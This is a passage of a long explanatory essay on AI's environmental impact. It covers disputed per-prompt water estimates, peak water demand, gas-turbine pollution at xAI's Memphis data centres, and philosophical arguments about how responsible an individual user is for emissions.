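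Chatbots could still offset some of their emissions by changing what their users do. At 0.28 grams of CO2 a prompt, the light user's 30 prompts a day emit about 3 kilograms a year, as much as a petrol car emits in a little under eight miles. If a chatbot's answers led that person to skip one drive of that length a year, they would offset the prompts' emissions, while one extra drive would double the total. Offsetting the roughly 590 kilograms a year from Wickham's coding agents would take nearly 1,500 fewer miles of driving. Nobody has measured whether chatbots lead people to drive, fly and buy more or less than they otherwise would.

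## Water use and air pollution near data centres

A tonne of CO2 saved in one place offsets a tonne emitted in another, but water use and air pollution do their harm locally. Driving less in Ohio doesn't help a town elsewhere that is running short of water or a family living beside a gas turbine. Yet the best-known claim about AI and water is about a single prompt, which is said to use up a bottle of drinking water.

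### From 50 prompts a bottle to one

The claim goes back to the group of Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside. The group's paper, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), estimated that GPT-3 consumed a 500 ml bottle of water for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers.

"Making AI Less 'Thirsty'" assumed that an answer used 4 Wh. Microsoft's American data centres evaporated 0.55 litres of water for each kWh their servers used, so cooling took 2.2 ml per answer. Power stations evaporated another 3.14 litres for each kWh they generated, and the data centres bought 1.17 kWh for every kWh that reached a server, which added 14.7 ml. The total was 16.9 ml, or about 30 answers per 500 ml bottle. A bottle covered about 10 answers in Washington state and 70 in Ireland. Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the paper, told The Markup (2023) that a bottle covered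 a conversation of roughly 20 to 50 questions and answers.

In September 2024 the Washington Post, using Ren's calculations, reported that GPT-4 consumed 519 ml of water to write one 100-word email. Thier (2025) repeated the figure in Fortune, in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT*. Masley lists Newsweek and the fact-checking site Snopes among the others that repeated it, in *I might have found the specific way*.

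The Post's figure assumed 140 Wh per email, 35 times the GPT-3 estimate. Ren never published the calculation, so Masley tried to reconstruct it. He thinks Ren started from a test of an open model with 70 billion parameters and multiplied by about 26, because GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. But according to the same reports, GPT-4 used only about 280 billion parameters at a time. According to Oviedo and colleagues, the test setup was also 4 to 20 times less efficient than a commercial one. Including two smaller errors, Masley estimates that the figure is 50 to 250 times too high.

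He admits that the errors may overlap, and the reconstruction is guesswork. A simpler check that doesn't depend on it is that a whole 10-kilowatt server would take 50 seconds to use 140 Wh, and these servers answer many prompts at once.

Ren has dropped the Post's figure, as Masley says in his interview with Bateman. In May 2026 Ren wrote to Masley that the estimate "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". According to Masley, Ren now estimates that an average chatbot answer uses about 15 ml of water, roughly 5 ml of it in the data centre, but is still more worried than Masley about AI's total water use.

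So Ren has gone back to roughly his original estimate of about 33 answers per bottle of water. If power stations account for 10 ml of the water used per answer, each answer must use 2 to 3 Wh of electricity, around ten times Google's median. That would be more plausible for a fairly long reasoning answer than for an ordinary one.

### One prompt with and without the power station

Google's figure for a median text prompt is 0.26 ml of water, or five drops. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the energy the computers use, excluding cooling and other overheads, by the 1.15 litres of water that Google's data centres evaporate per kWh. They did not count water used at power stations. Ren objected that Google was "just hiding the critical information", according to PC Gamer.

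Elsworth and colleagues also say their result is orders of magnitude below Li and colleagues' earlier estimate of 50 ml, but that estimate included water used by power stations. The comparable figure from Li and colleagues is the 2.2 ml used on site, about eight times Google's.

The answer also depends on whether one counts water withdrawn or water consumed. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, aquifer or pipe, and consumption is the part that isn't returned, mostly because it evaporates. US power stations withdraw about 44 litres per kWh and evaporate about 3. The table applies these different counts to Google's 0.24 Wh prompt.

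| What the count includes | Water per prompt | Prompts per 500 ml bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Water evaporated in the data centre | 0.26 ml | 1,900 |
| Plus power stations, without reservoirs | 0.6 ml | 800 |
| Plus power stations, with reservoirs | 1.0 ml | 500 |
| The same, with a higher estimate for power stations | 1.3 ml | 380 |
| All water withdrawn, on site and at power stations | 10.8 ml | 46 |

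The reservoir rows differ because Li and colleagues count water that evaporates from lakes behind hydroelectric dams. Masley estimates that this is about half the water consumed by the American grid, and points out that it would evaporate whether or not a data centre used the power. This is the same as the distinction between average and marginal emissions. The 0.6 ml figure is better for judging what a prompt adds.

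Only part of the water used for AI is drinking water. Data centres mostly cool with treated water from the public supply, because dirty water clogs pipes and breeds bacteria. Power stations mostly use water that isn't fit to drink.

Masley puts the average American's water footprint at 422 gallons (about 1,600 litres) a day, including the water used to produce food and goods. The light user's 30 prompts a day would add 0.002% to that at 1 ml each, 0.03% at Ren's 15 ml, and only about 1% even if the bottle claim were true.

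A typical agent task uses about 150 Wh, close to what the Post assumed for an email. At Google's rate of water use for cooling and the American average for power stations, that consumes about 630 ml of water, so one bottle per request is roughly right for an agent. A programmer working with coding agents would use about 9 litres a day, still less than 1% of the daily footprint.

### The error in *Empire of AI*

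Undark (2025) reports that Karen Hao acknowledged a mistake in another widely repeated claim after Masley questioned the number. Her book *Empire of AI* said that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, a community near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents used.

Hao (2025) explains that a Chilean government document labelled residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, a unit a thousand times larger. In litres, the figures would mean that each of the 88,000 residents used about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass. Hao accepts that checking whether the number made sense would have caught the error.

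The correct figures are 5.33 billion litres a year for the data centre and 5.10 billion for the residents, so it could use 4.5% more than they do. The data centre's figure assumes that it would draw its permitted maximum of 169 litres a second all year. Masley, in *Requests for journalists covering AI and the environment*, objects to treating permitted amounts as actual use, because operators ask for enough to cover extreme conditions. If the Chilean site's average use were a sixth of its peak, as it is at some American data centres, it would use about 17% as much as the residents. Hao replies that any particular reduction would be speculation. She also notes that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought a 48% increase for three existing data centres.

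A second correction matters more for AI as a whole. Hao had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027, and changed the word to "use". That range is the projection by Li and colleagues for water withdrawal, equal to 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres. They projected consumption of only 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, so the original wording overstated it elevenfold. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) still gives the larger range as AI's "water footprint" without saying that it measures withdrawal.

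### A small share of the national total

American data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the roughly 132 billion that the country consumed, according to a calculation by Masley that Willison (2025) quotes. Most of the data centres' use was unrelated to AI. Li and colleagues cite a government-backed projection that on-site consumption could reach 280 billion litres a year in 2028, up to four times the 2023 level. That would be only about 0.15% of national consumption, not counting water used by power stations.

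Farming uses far more water than data centres. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, another paper from Ren's group, put crop irrigation at 43% of American water withdrawals and power stations that make steam at 42.5%. Comparisons with other industries vary. Masley calculates that all of Scotland's data centres use 4% as much water as one large car factory, but Li and colleagues found that one technology company's data centres evaporated over 23 billion litres in 2023, about as much as a well-known drinks company consumes.

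Masley reports that data centres use 0.12% of the water in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, while golf courses use 3.8%, over 30 times as much. News stories often present data centres there as a threat to the desert's water, but at present these fears look exaggerated. A small annual share doesn't show, however, whether local pipes can meet demand on the hottest days.

In the national percentage, a gallon used in a wet state also counts the same as one used in a desert. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites an estimate that the West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's water footprint when water is weighted by scarcity.

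### Peak days

Water utilities have to build enough capacity for the hottest day of the year, when demand is highest and data centres with evaporative cooling also need the most water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives measured figures for two places. In West Des Moines, Iowa, the large data centres' busiest month was 4.3 times their monthly average, which implies that their busiest day was at least 6.45 times the daily average. In the area served by Prince William Water in northern Virginia, the data centres' daily peak was ten times their average. For ordinary customers, the daily peak is 1.5 to 2.5 times the average.

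A group of homes and a data centre could each use 73 million gallons of water a year, or 0.2 million a day on average. On their busiest day, the homes would need at most 0.5 million gallons, but a data centre like those in West Des Moines would need about 1.3 million. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average American water system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. That would be enough for the homes on their busiest day, but not for the data centre.

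A data centre's permitted maximum is a bad guide to how much water it will use in a year, as Masley says, but the utility has to be able to deliver the maximum.

Han and colleagues describe what happens when a local water system can't readily supply a data centre. Newton County, Georgia, received a request for 6 million gallons a day for a data centre, and an official said "we just don't have the water". In Wisconsin, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day in a town with less than 2 million to spare led to upgrades costing over $100 million, which the developer paid for. In Indiana, a technology company may have to wait until 2031 for its full 8 million gallons a day.

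Data centres also evaporate about three quarters of the water they take, compared with 12% for other users of public supplies, so less returns to rivers for people downstream.

Han and colleagues project that American data centres will take 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030. To meet the centres' peak demand, utilities would have to add 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of capacity, roughly what New York City uses. If data centres cut their water use per kWh by 10% a year, the added capacity needed falls to 227 to 604 million gallons a day. These projections rely on a few local records, because companies rarely disclose their peak water use. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) found that only one of the studies it assessed had quantified peak needs.

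An operator can avoid the problem with dry cooling, but that uses more electricity. One company said evaporative cooling would cut electricity demand at its Louisiana site by 25% to 35% during summer peaks, according to sources cited by Han and colleagues. A town that refuses to supply water may therefore shift the strain to the power grid.

So far the documented harm is mostly expense and delay. Masley says none of the country's roughly 5,400 data centres has drained an aquifer or cut off a community's water. Ren wrote in November 2023 that AI had not yet tangibly taken away essential water resources, though he found the trend "definitely concerning". Either the developer or the ratepayers may pay for new pipes, and which of them pays can matter more to a town than its data centre's share of the county's water.

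### The gas turbines in Memphis

The case for local harm is stronger for air pollution than for water use, at least around xAI's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The company, which SpaceX bought in 2026 and now calls SpaceXAI, uses them to train its chatbot, Grok. When the grid couldn't supply enough power quickly, the company brought in gas turbines. These emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog and fine particles.

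The first data centre, Colossus, opened in 2024 in a part of south Memphis that already had factories and a gas power station. Researchers at the University of Tennessee analysed satellite data for TIME and found that average nitrogen dioxide in the area rose only 3%, but peak levels rose 79% immediately around the data centre and 9% in Boxtown, a nearby neighbourhood. The researchers thought the peaks mattered more, because high concentrations do more damage. The city's own tests covered only two days, and a critic quoted by MLK50, a local news site, said the wind was blowing the wrong way for them to detect much pollution.

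Local officials gave the site a permit, and opponents appealed. In December 2025 the air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, although several members had serious concerns, according to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the opponents.

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The company began running trailer-mounted turbines there in late 2025. Mississippi classed the turbines as portable and so allowed them to run for up to a year without air permits. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even temporary turbines need permits, but the company kept adding them. By July there were 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, the journalist Austyn Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (2026). That is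 enough to power more than 1.4 million homes. Neighbours also complain of a constant drone, despite a $7 million sound wall.

Lee (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used measurements from two satellites and found that the turbines raised nitrogen dioxide over the area by about half. None of 656 urban locations across the country had a more unusual increase since 2020. The hotspot has 116,000 residents, most of them Black. Two thirds live in Tennessee, whose regulators didn't authorise the turbines. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) also detected the plant's emissions, using a NASA instrument that takes hourly readings.

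Satellites measure nitrogen dioxide in the whole column of air above a place, not just in the air people breathe at street level. The hotspot has no official monitor for the gas, and neither satellite study measured illness. But the increase is large and grew as the company added turbines, so there is little doubt that the turbines are the source.

When the civil rights group NAACP sued in April 2026, it counted 27 turbines and asked for penalties of up to $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). The Justice Department intervened on the company's side, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. In October a judge rejected its attempt to end the case, according to *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* by Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's legal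 representatives.

SpaceXAI replies that the turbines are temporary. It told the Memphis Flyer (2026) that it had agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all of them by July 2027. They will be replaced by a permanent plant of 41 turbines, which received a Clean Air Act permit in March 2026. SpaceXAI had removed 11 by the end of August, according to *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026). Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the agreement allows another year of illegal pollution.

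Lee argues that such equipment may not be temporary, because the firm that leases the turbines spreads their cost over 25 years and one of its contracts with another data centre could last 18 years. The permanent plant will have legal limits on its pollution, but it will still burn gas beside the same neighbourhoods. In November xAI installed eight converted jet engines there, with permits that allow a 25% higher limit for pollutants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*.

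## What an individual user is responsible for

People who live near the Southaven turbines would have a much stronger complaint against the company that runs them than against a stranger in another state who asks Grok for a recipe, because the turbines would have run that day without the question. But the company installed them because it expects many people to use Grok. Philosophers have long argued about cases like this, where a group does serious harm although no single member seems to make a difference. Their usual examples are driving and eating meat, but most of the arguments also apply to AI.

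### One Sunday drive

The best-known argument that individuals are not responsible is *It's Not My Fault* (2005), by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. He imagines taking a petrol-hungry SUV out on a Sunday just for fun, goes through the moral principles that might forbid the drive, and concludes that none of them does. Climate change happens because billions of people burn fuel, and it would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He thinks the duty lies with governments, so people should enjoy the drive while campaigning for a law against it. On this view, a person could use a chatbot every day and still demand strict rules for data centres.

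In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong allows that it would be morally better not to waste petrol on the drive, and that people who regularly take such drives should perhaps feel guilty. He denies only that the driver breaks an obligation. Vance (2025) opposes him in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong* but still finds the argument that one person's emissions are a negligible share of the total compelling.

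Defenders of AI sometimes sound like Sinnott-Armstrong, but Masley, the best-known of them, holds that individual footprints make up society's footprint and that people should behave as they would want the whole group to behave. He defends prompts because they are a tiny part of a person's footprint. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument would excuse a flight as readily as a prompt, which would make Masley's comparisons between the two pointless.

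### Harms too small to notice

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's classic example of a contribution that seems useless. Ten thousand men in a desert are in pain from thirst, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to feel any better. But if everyone keeps their pint for that reason, the men get no water.

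Parfit thought an effect can matter morally even if nobody can notice it. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applies this to a factory whose smoke gives each of a vast number of people one molecule of poison. The owner harms each of them imperceptibly, and these harms add up to the factory's full share of the illness. The CO2 from a prompt spreads in much the same way.

Kagan doesn't think this covers every case. He describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each raising the current too little for the victim to feel. If the only harm is pain, and 778 flipped switches feel exactly like 777, it is hard to say what harm the person who flipped the 778th did.

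### Small chances of a large harm

Kagan's main argument is about expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order, which causes the farm to raise and kill another 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected harm is one death, the same as if the butcher ordered a bird for each customer.

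More generally, suppose *n* purchases together do harm *B* and good *g*, and one purchase in *n* triggers all the harm. Each buyer then does expected harm of *B*/*n* and good of *g*/*n*. If *B* is larger than *g*, every purchase is expected to do more harm than good, even though nearly all of them turn out to be harmless.

AI servers process prompts in batches, much as a butcher orders meat by the crate. If a server can write answers for 32 people at once, it uses little extra energy for the thirty-second person, but the thirty-third may need a new batch. Users can't tell which place they have, so on average each causes about a thirty-second of a batch, which is roughly what an average energy figure per prompt measures.

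Kagan believes that the torture machine must have a trigger too. Somewhere between no pain and agony, one more switch must change how the victim feels, or a thousand switches would feel the same as none. Nefsky objects that pain may be vague in the way that a heap of sand is, with no exact grain at which it becomes a heap. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr, 2024) concludes that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show his conclusion to be wrong.

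Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, makes an objection that matters more for AI. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the buyer of shirt 18,001 would trigger 5,000 extra shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer should expect to cause about one extra shirt. But given Richard's sales record, the chance of being buyer 18,001 is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is close to zero. Budolfson thinks meat is similar, because wholesalers and shops always have some waste that absorbs one customer's choice.

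Kagan and Budolfson disagree mainly about what a buyer can know. If sales could plausibly fall anywhere in a range that includes several triggers, the chance of hitting one is about what Kagan says. If there is reliable slack, as in Richard's basement, that chance is much smaller. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a post on the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's blog, discusses Nefsky's use of the same point about buffers in supply chains.

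Budolfson also applies his argument to electricity, which is his weakest example. He says that someone who turns off the lights only slightly changes the local voltage, and that no power station responds. But a grid has almost no buffer like a stock of unsold T-shirts, because power stations have to match demand within seconds. One lamp's effect can't be traced, but on average less demand means less fuel burned. A prompt's electricity use therefore has a real expected effect on emissions.

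### Does one person's CO2 change the climate?

Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* sets out a separate argument by Budolfson about the climate itself. Suppose that one car trip pushes CO2 past a level that brings on a drought. With so many other people emitting, someone else would have pushed it past that level an imperceptible moment later, so the trip would have changed only the timing.

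The Oxford philosopher John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny difference in timing can change where a storm strikes or how bad it is. Nefsky answers that a random change is as likely to make the storm milder as worse, so these chances cancel out.

She prefers to reply that emissions may one day peak just as the world crosses a threshold, in which case nobody else would have crossed it a moment later. She thinks this is very unlikely, and concludes that a single drive has at most a tiny chance of doing harm.

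Nefsky probably underrates this reply. Much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries, and warming will stop only when the world nearly stops adding more. The final total will then include the lasting effect of nearly every tonne, and no later emissions will make that effect irrelevant. If there are many thresholds, the chance that one person's emissions crossed one is very small, but it grows with the amount emitted.

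That is close to Broome's own position. In abstracts collected in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (Broome, 2024), he argues that harm is roughly proportional to cumulative emissions. He says each person's emissions may or may not do actual harm but certainly do expected harm, and he calls philosophers who deny this "individual denialists".

In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people in the future. He multiplied the person's share of all emissions by a rough total for the harm of climate change. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, sets out a calculation of this kind and objects that it leaves out the probability of each effect.

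Kagan shows why shares can mislead. If five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, each person's share is five lives, but the fifth person saved nobody. The problem is smaller for climate change if Broome is right that harm rises roughly in proportion to emissions, because a person's share is then fairly close to the difference that person makes.

### A year of AI use as expected harm

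A better method is to estimate the effect of adding CO2 to what the world would otherwise emit. Bressler's widely cited 2021 estimate, reported by Columbia University's climate news site State of the Planet, is that every 4,434 tonnes on top of the 2020 rate of emissions would cause one extra death by 2100. That is as much as 3.5 Americans or 146 Nigerians emit in a lifetime.

Broome estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does very little about climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately well. On Bressler's numbers, an American emits about 1,270 tonnes in a lifetime, so Broome's estimates work out to between 12 seconds and just under three minutes of life lost per kilogram.

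The table applies both estimates to a year of AI use. The light user sends 30 text prompts a day. The heavy user is Wickham, the programmer with the coding agents, and the table uses the corrected figure for his emissions.

| One year of | CO2 | Expected deaths by 2100 (Bressler) | Expected loss of life (Broome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user's prompts | 1 kg | 1 in 4.4 million | 12 seconds to 3 minutes |
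| An equal share of all American AI electricity | 36 kg | 1 in 120,000 | 7 minutes to 1.6 hours |
| Heavy user's coding agents | 590 kg | 1 in 7,500 | 2 to 27 hours |
| Everything an average American does | 15 tonnes | 1 in 300 | 2 days to 4 weeks |

If coal supplied all the extra electricity, the heavy user's figure would rise to about 1 in 2,800.

These numbers are rough. Bressler counted only temperature-related deaths and stopped at 2100, so he left out floods, hunger and later centuries. Broome calls his estimate very tentative, and his two cases differ by a factor of 13 depending on what governments do. Both calculations also assume that a kilogram does a thousandth of the harm of a tonne, which Budolfson disputes.

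Even so, they give a light user little reason to worry about the harm. If a hundred million people each sent 30 prompts a day for a year, this would emit about 100,000 tonnes, which at Bressler's rate would cause about 23 deaths by 2100. All the world's data centres emit 189 million tonnes a year, which would cause about 43,000 deaths. Someone can reasonably be untroubled by the first row of the table and still think that 43,000 deaths from each year of operation is a serious matter for the companies and governments responsible.

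The heavy user's emissions can also be judged by the cost of the damage they do. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of CO2 at about $190. At that rate, the light user does about 19 cents of damage a year, and the heavy user about $112. At Wickham's rate of spending, around $11,000 a year, paying for the damage would add about 1% to the bill. Broome criticises the agency's figure because it values lives by what people would pay to protect them, without adjusting for poor people being able to pay less. Adjusting for this would probably raise the figure, since many of the people most at risk are poor.

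Broome says in *Climate Matters* that people have a duty to offset all their emissions, which costs a light AI user almost nothing. He also thinks that a tonne of emissions does far more harm than it costs a rich person to avoid, so few rich people have an excuse for emitting it. That argument applies to a heavy user whose AI agents do work of little value, but it has less force against someone whose agents save weeks of skilled labour.

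### How low is low enough

Nefsky thinks judging actions one at a time gives strange results even if the calculations of expected harm are right. She describes Ms Lavish, who heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV for fun every Sunday, and Ms Green, who lives in a tiny flat, cycles almost everywhere and occasionally drives an old car to the woods for a hike. Suppose one of Green's drives emits as much as one of Lavish's and gives as much pleasure. Judging each drive by its expected harm would make both wrong or both fine, and if both are fine, so is every other drive Lavish takes.

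She accepts neither result and proposes that people have a duty to keep their emissions low enough over time. Green can then take her drive without needing a strong excuse, while Lavish does wrong through her overall way of life, even if no single trip is wrong.

A believer in the expected-harm theory could reply that Green does do something slightly wrong, but much less often than Lavish. Nefsky finds that implausible, but she concedes that her argument won't convince anyone who already holds the theory. Her view is still closer to how most people think about a footprint, and it suits AI well because it makes the question depend on someone's total emissions, so nobody needs to justify each prompt.

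The answer then depends on what counts as low enough, which Nefsky leaves open. Suppose someone is trying to emit only two tonnes of CO2 a year, far less than most people in rich countries do. A light user's prompts would take up 0.05% of that, while coding agents that emit 590 kilograms a year would take up almost 30%. The same agents would add 4% to the average American's already large footprint, and that person could make much bigger cuts elsewhere. So on any of these views, a light user has almost no reason to cut back, while a heavy user has about as much reason as someone who takes a couple of long flights a year.

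### Does one more subscriber lead to a new data centre?

None of these calculations includes the effect of a person's demand on what companies build. Masley's guess of 96 kWh a year per AI user is equivalent to a constant 11 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre would serve about nine million people. If companies built exactly one for every nine million new users, Kagan's argument would apply directly. Each new user would have a one in nine million chance of triggering the construction of another data centre, which gives an expected effect of 11 watts.

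At the moment the industry looks more like Richard's T-shirt business. Companies choose sites and order chips years ahead, based on forecasts and with investors' money, and much of what they build is for training or for products that don't exist yet. Shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections also limit how fast they can build. If one person cancels a subscription, the company can give the spare capacity to another customer or to its researchers, and the next data centre opens when it would have anyway.

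But the slack may not last. Investors watch user numbers and revenue, and if the whole industry fell well short of its forecasts, companies would cancel projects. Nobody outside the companies knows how far away that point is, so users are back in the position of Kagan's customer at the butcher's counter. One person's long-run effect on construction is therefore probably between zero and the average share. Researchers could narrow the range by checking how much companies cut their building plans after missing a sales target, but nobody seems to have done this.

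A user's responsibility depends on what they spend as well as how much they use AI. Budolfson argues that someone who buys a chicken isn't complicit in factory farming, because the purchase doesn't change the farm's revenue. That defence is weaker for AI, because a subscription goes straight to the company, with no supermarket in between. Someone on a free plan uses electricity that the company pays for, but adds to the user numbers it shows investors. People who see AI output they never requested add to those numbers too. Customers who pay thousands of dollars a year for agents give companies a much stronger reason to build data centres.

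### What users can't arrange for themselves

A user can't make a data centre run on wind power, move it away from a dry town or decide who pays for a new power line. Users also can't choose the cleanest chatbot, because companies don't publish comparable figures. People who take a systemic view conclude that companies and the governments that regulate them bear most of the responsibility.

COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* is the largest international attempt so far to settle those questions. The summit's presidency released the text in October 2026 and launched the pledge on 16 November. Countries, companies, cities and campaign groups can sign it. Signatories promise to power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, buy and manage AI responsibly, support reporting of its environmental impact and finance the use of AI against climate change.

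The pledge's objectives are voluntary and, according to its text, "create no new obligations". Signatories commit only to "appropriately allocating" grid costs, which leaves open whether a technology company or a household pays for a new transmission line. In an annex, governments can also opt to ask AI companies for energy data or to require clean power for AI infrastructure, but only "progressively" and as national circumstances allow. Signatories will review their progress at each annual summit from COP32 until 2030.

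World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) came out before the pledge's launch. Evan Tachovsky, who leads the institute's work on data and AI, thought the pledge set the right direction but had no way to hold anyone to it. He also thought it lacked any commitment to involve communities in decisions about data centres, or to protect them from water shortages and air pollution. He wants governments to make companies disclose their energy and water use, run on clean power and pay for their own grid upgrades, and to give local people a say from the start.

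At the launch Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, rejected one of the industry's main defences, saying "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now," according to Borenstein and McDermott. Former US vice president Al Gore wants data centres to run on carbon-free energy but worries less than others about AI's emissions. He said Stern had forecast that AI would save 6% to 9% of greenhouse gas emissions by 2030.

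Stiell's argument holds even if Gore's forecast is right, because developers could pursue those savings while powering their data centres cleanly. A company could reasonably ask for credit for savings it has already caused, but a forecast of savings gives it no reason to choose gas over solar today.

Some of the best opportunities depend on where companies build data centres. Borenstein and McDermott also report an IEA estimate that data centres could heat about 10% of European homes by 2030, if cities piped all the centres' waste heat into district heating. Only planners, utilities and developers can arrange that.

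An individual can still press for these things. Nefsky points out that the same puzzle applies to activism, since one more signature on a petition rarely changes a government's decision. But the odds are often better in local politics. A council may hear from a few dozen people before it votes on a data centre, so one well-prepared speaker has a much better chance of affecting the result than one subscriber among hundreds of millions.

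### BP's calculator

Both sides often bring up the history of the personal carbon footprint. The concept grew out of the "ecological footprint", which researchers in Canada developed in the 1990s to measure how much land a population needs. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP promoted the carbon version in a large advertising campaign, and in 2004 it put a calculator online for people to work out their own. Critics have said ever since that BP was shifting attention from the firms that sell oil to the customers who burn it.

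Joshi thinks that AI companies are doing the same thing when they publish a figure for a single prompt. Defenders of AI use can reply that somebody who scolds a friend for using ChatGPT is also treating a problem of power stations and planning permits as a matter of personal guilt. According to Kellogg Insight, Roling sees a familiar pattern in climate debates, in which people misjudge their own behaviour because they don't compare it with companies' decisions.

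Both complaints are fair up to a point. BP's motives don't make the arithmetic wrong, and a footprint still helps people compare their own choices, such as a flight and a train. But it can't show whether a company should build a gas plant, however small the figure per prompt is or however guilty a user feels.

### Showing students their emissions

A modern version of BP's calculator would put the footprint in the chat window. Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Slow Down*, tested one on 89 computing students in an ethics course at an American university. The students used a chatbot with a default setting and five "eco modes", which emitted less carbon but answered more slowly. The eco modes saved energy by grouping more requests together and, in most cases, using fewer chips. The researchers also assumed that these modes ran in a data centre on a cleaner grid. The interface showed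 the students how much carbon they had saved, with comparisons such as the equivalent distance driven in a petrol car.

About 45% of choices favoured the mildest eco mode, in which text appeared at roughly half the normal speed. Under 5% favoured the slowest, which took about ten times as long to write each word. Students with strong environmental values were much keener on the mildest mode, but their enthusiasm faded as the delays grew. Nearly two thirds said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly.

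Many students said they had learned something, and one remarked that "even a simple chat has a carbon emission". But the interface greatly exaggerated how much they could save. Kim and colleagues calculated that the mildest mode saved about 12 grams of CO2 per query, or 14.6 kilograms a year. The saving per query is more than 40 times what Masley thinks an entire prompt emits. It is so large because the default setting used four chips to answer one request at a time, whereas a commercial service already handles many requests together. The students turned down the slower modes despite the exaggerated benefit, so accurate figures would probably persuade even fewer of them.

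The study has other limits. The students knew that the modes were meant to be green, which may have made them more willing to choose one. Stated preferences in a classroom can also differ from habits at home. Still, the study suggests that carbon labels won't do much to reduce AI's energy use unless the cleaner option is nearly as fast. Companies can make such an option the default without asking users.

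### Restraint for other reasons

Some people avoid AI without believing that their own emissions matter. Joshi's boycott is meant to pressure companies, and others want to help set a norm or live by their values. Nefsky tests reasons like these by imagining someone who pours a pint of water into a cart for thirsty men only to show solidarity with them. Holding up a banner would show solidarity just as well, and the person could keep the water. She concludes that such reasons can add to the case for acting but can't replace an explanation of how the act might help.

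A boycott can pass this test because it could help in ways other than cutting emissions. It takes away revenue and users, and it might make politicians bolder. But a company can't tell someone who quietly stopped using its chatbot on principle from someone who got bored with it. A campaign is more likely to work if its members say why they are leaving and what would bring them back, such as the company publishing its total energy use. It would also do more if it recruited heavy users and businesses, whose money companies would miss.

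Norms spread in small ways. Nefsky notes that a friend who sees green products in her house might buy some too, though she thinks most people have only a tiny chance of influencing enough others to affect the climate. She quotes another philosopher, Garrett Cullity, who finds it "fanciful" to think that using less energy sends an effective political signal by itself, although joining a lobbying movement can. It also matters which norms spread. A norm against leaving agents running on pointless tasks could save a good deal of energy, while one against asking a chatbot for a recipe would save almost none and might persuade people that they had done their part.

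Integrity is the reason to abstain that depends least on results. Someone who believes AI companies are doing serious wrong may not want to be their customer, just as a pacifist may refuse to own shares in an arms maker without expecting to stop a war. Nefsky's banner is a weaker objection here, because the person isn't trying to relieve anyone's thirst. But integrity is a reason to abstain only for people who hold that belief. Someone who thinks AI is worth having and that governments should regulate its power supply more strictly can use a chatbot with a clear conscience, just as a driver can campaign for better buses.

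## Whether singling out AI is inconsistent

People who condemn AI for its footprint are often told they have no right to, because they eat beef, fly abroad, stream television or buy new clothes. The charge is selective environmentalism, or condemning one activity while accepting others with larger footprints. *The Moral Panic Over AI's Carbon Footprint* calls AI the one technology people feel entitled to condemn "while scrolling Netflix in bed". The post estimates that streaming for two hours a day in Britain emits 2 to 4 kilograms of CO2 a month, compared with 0.02 kilograms for eight AI queries a day.

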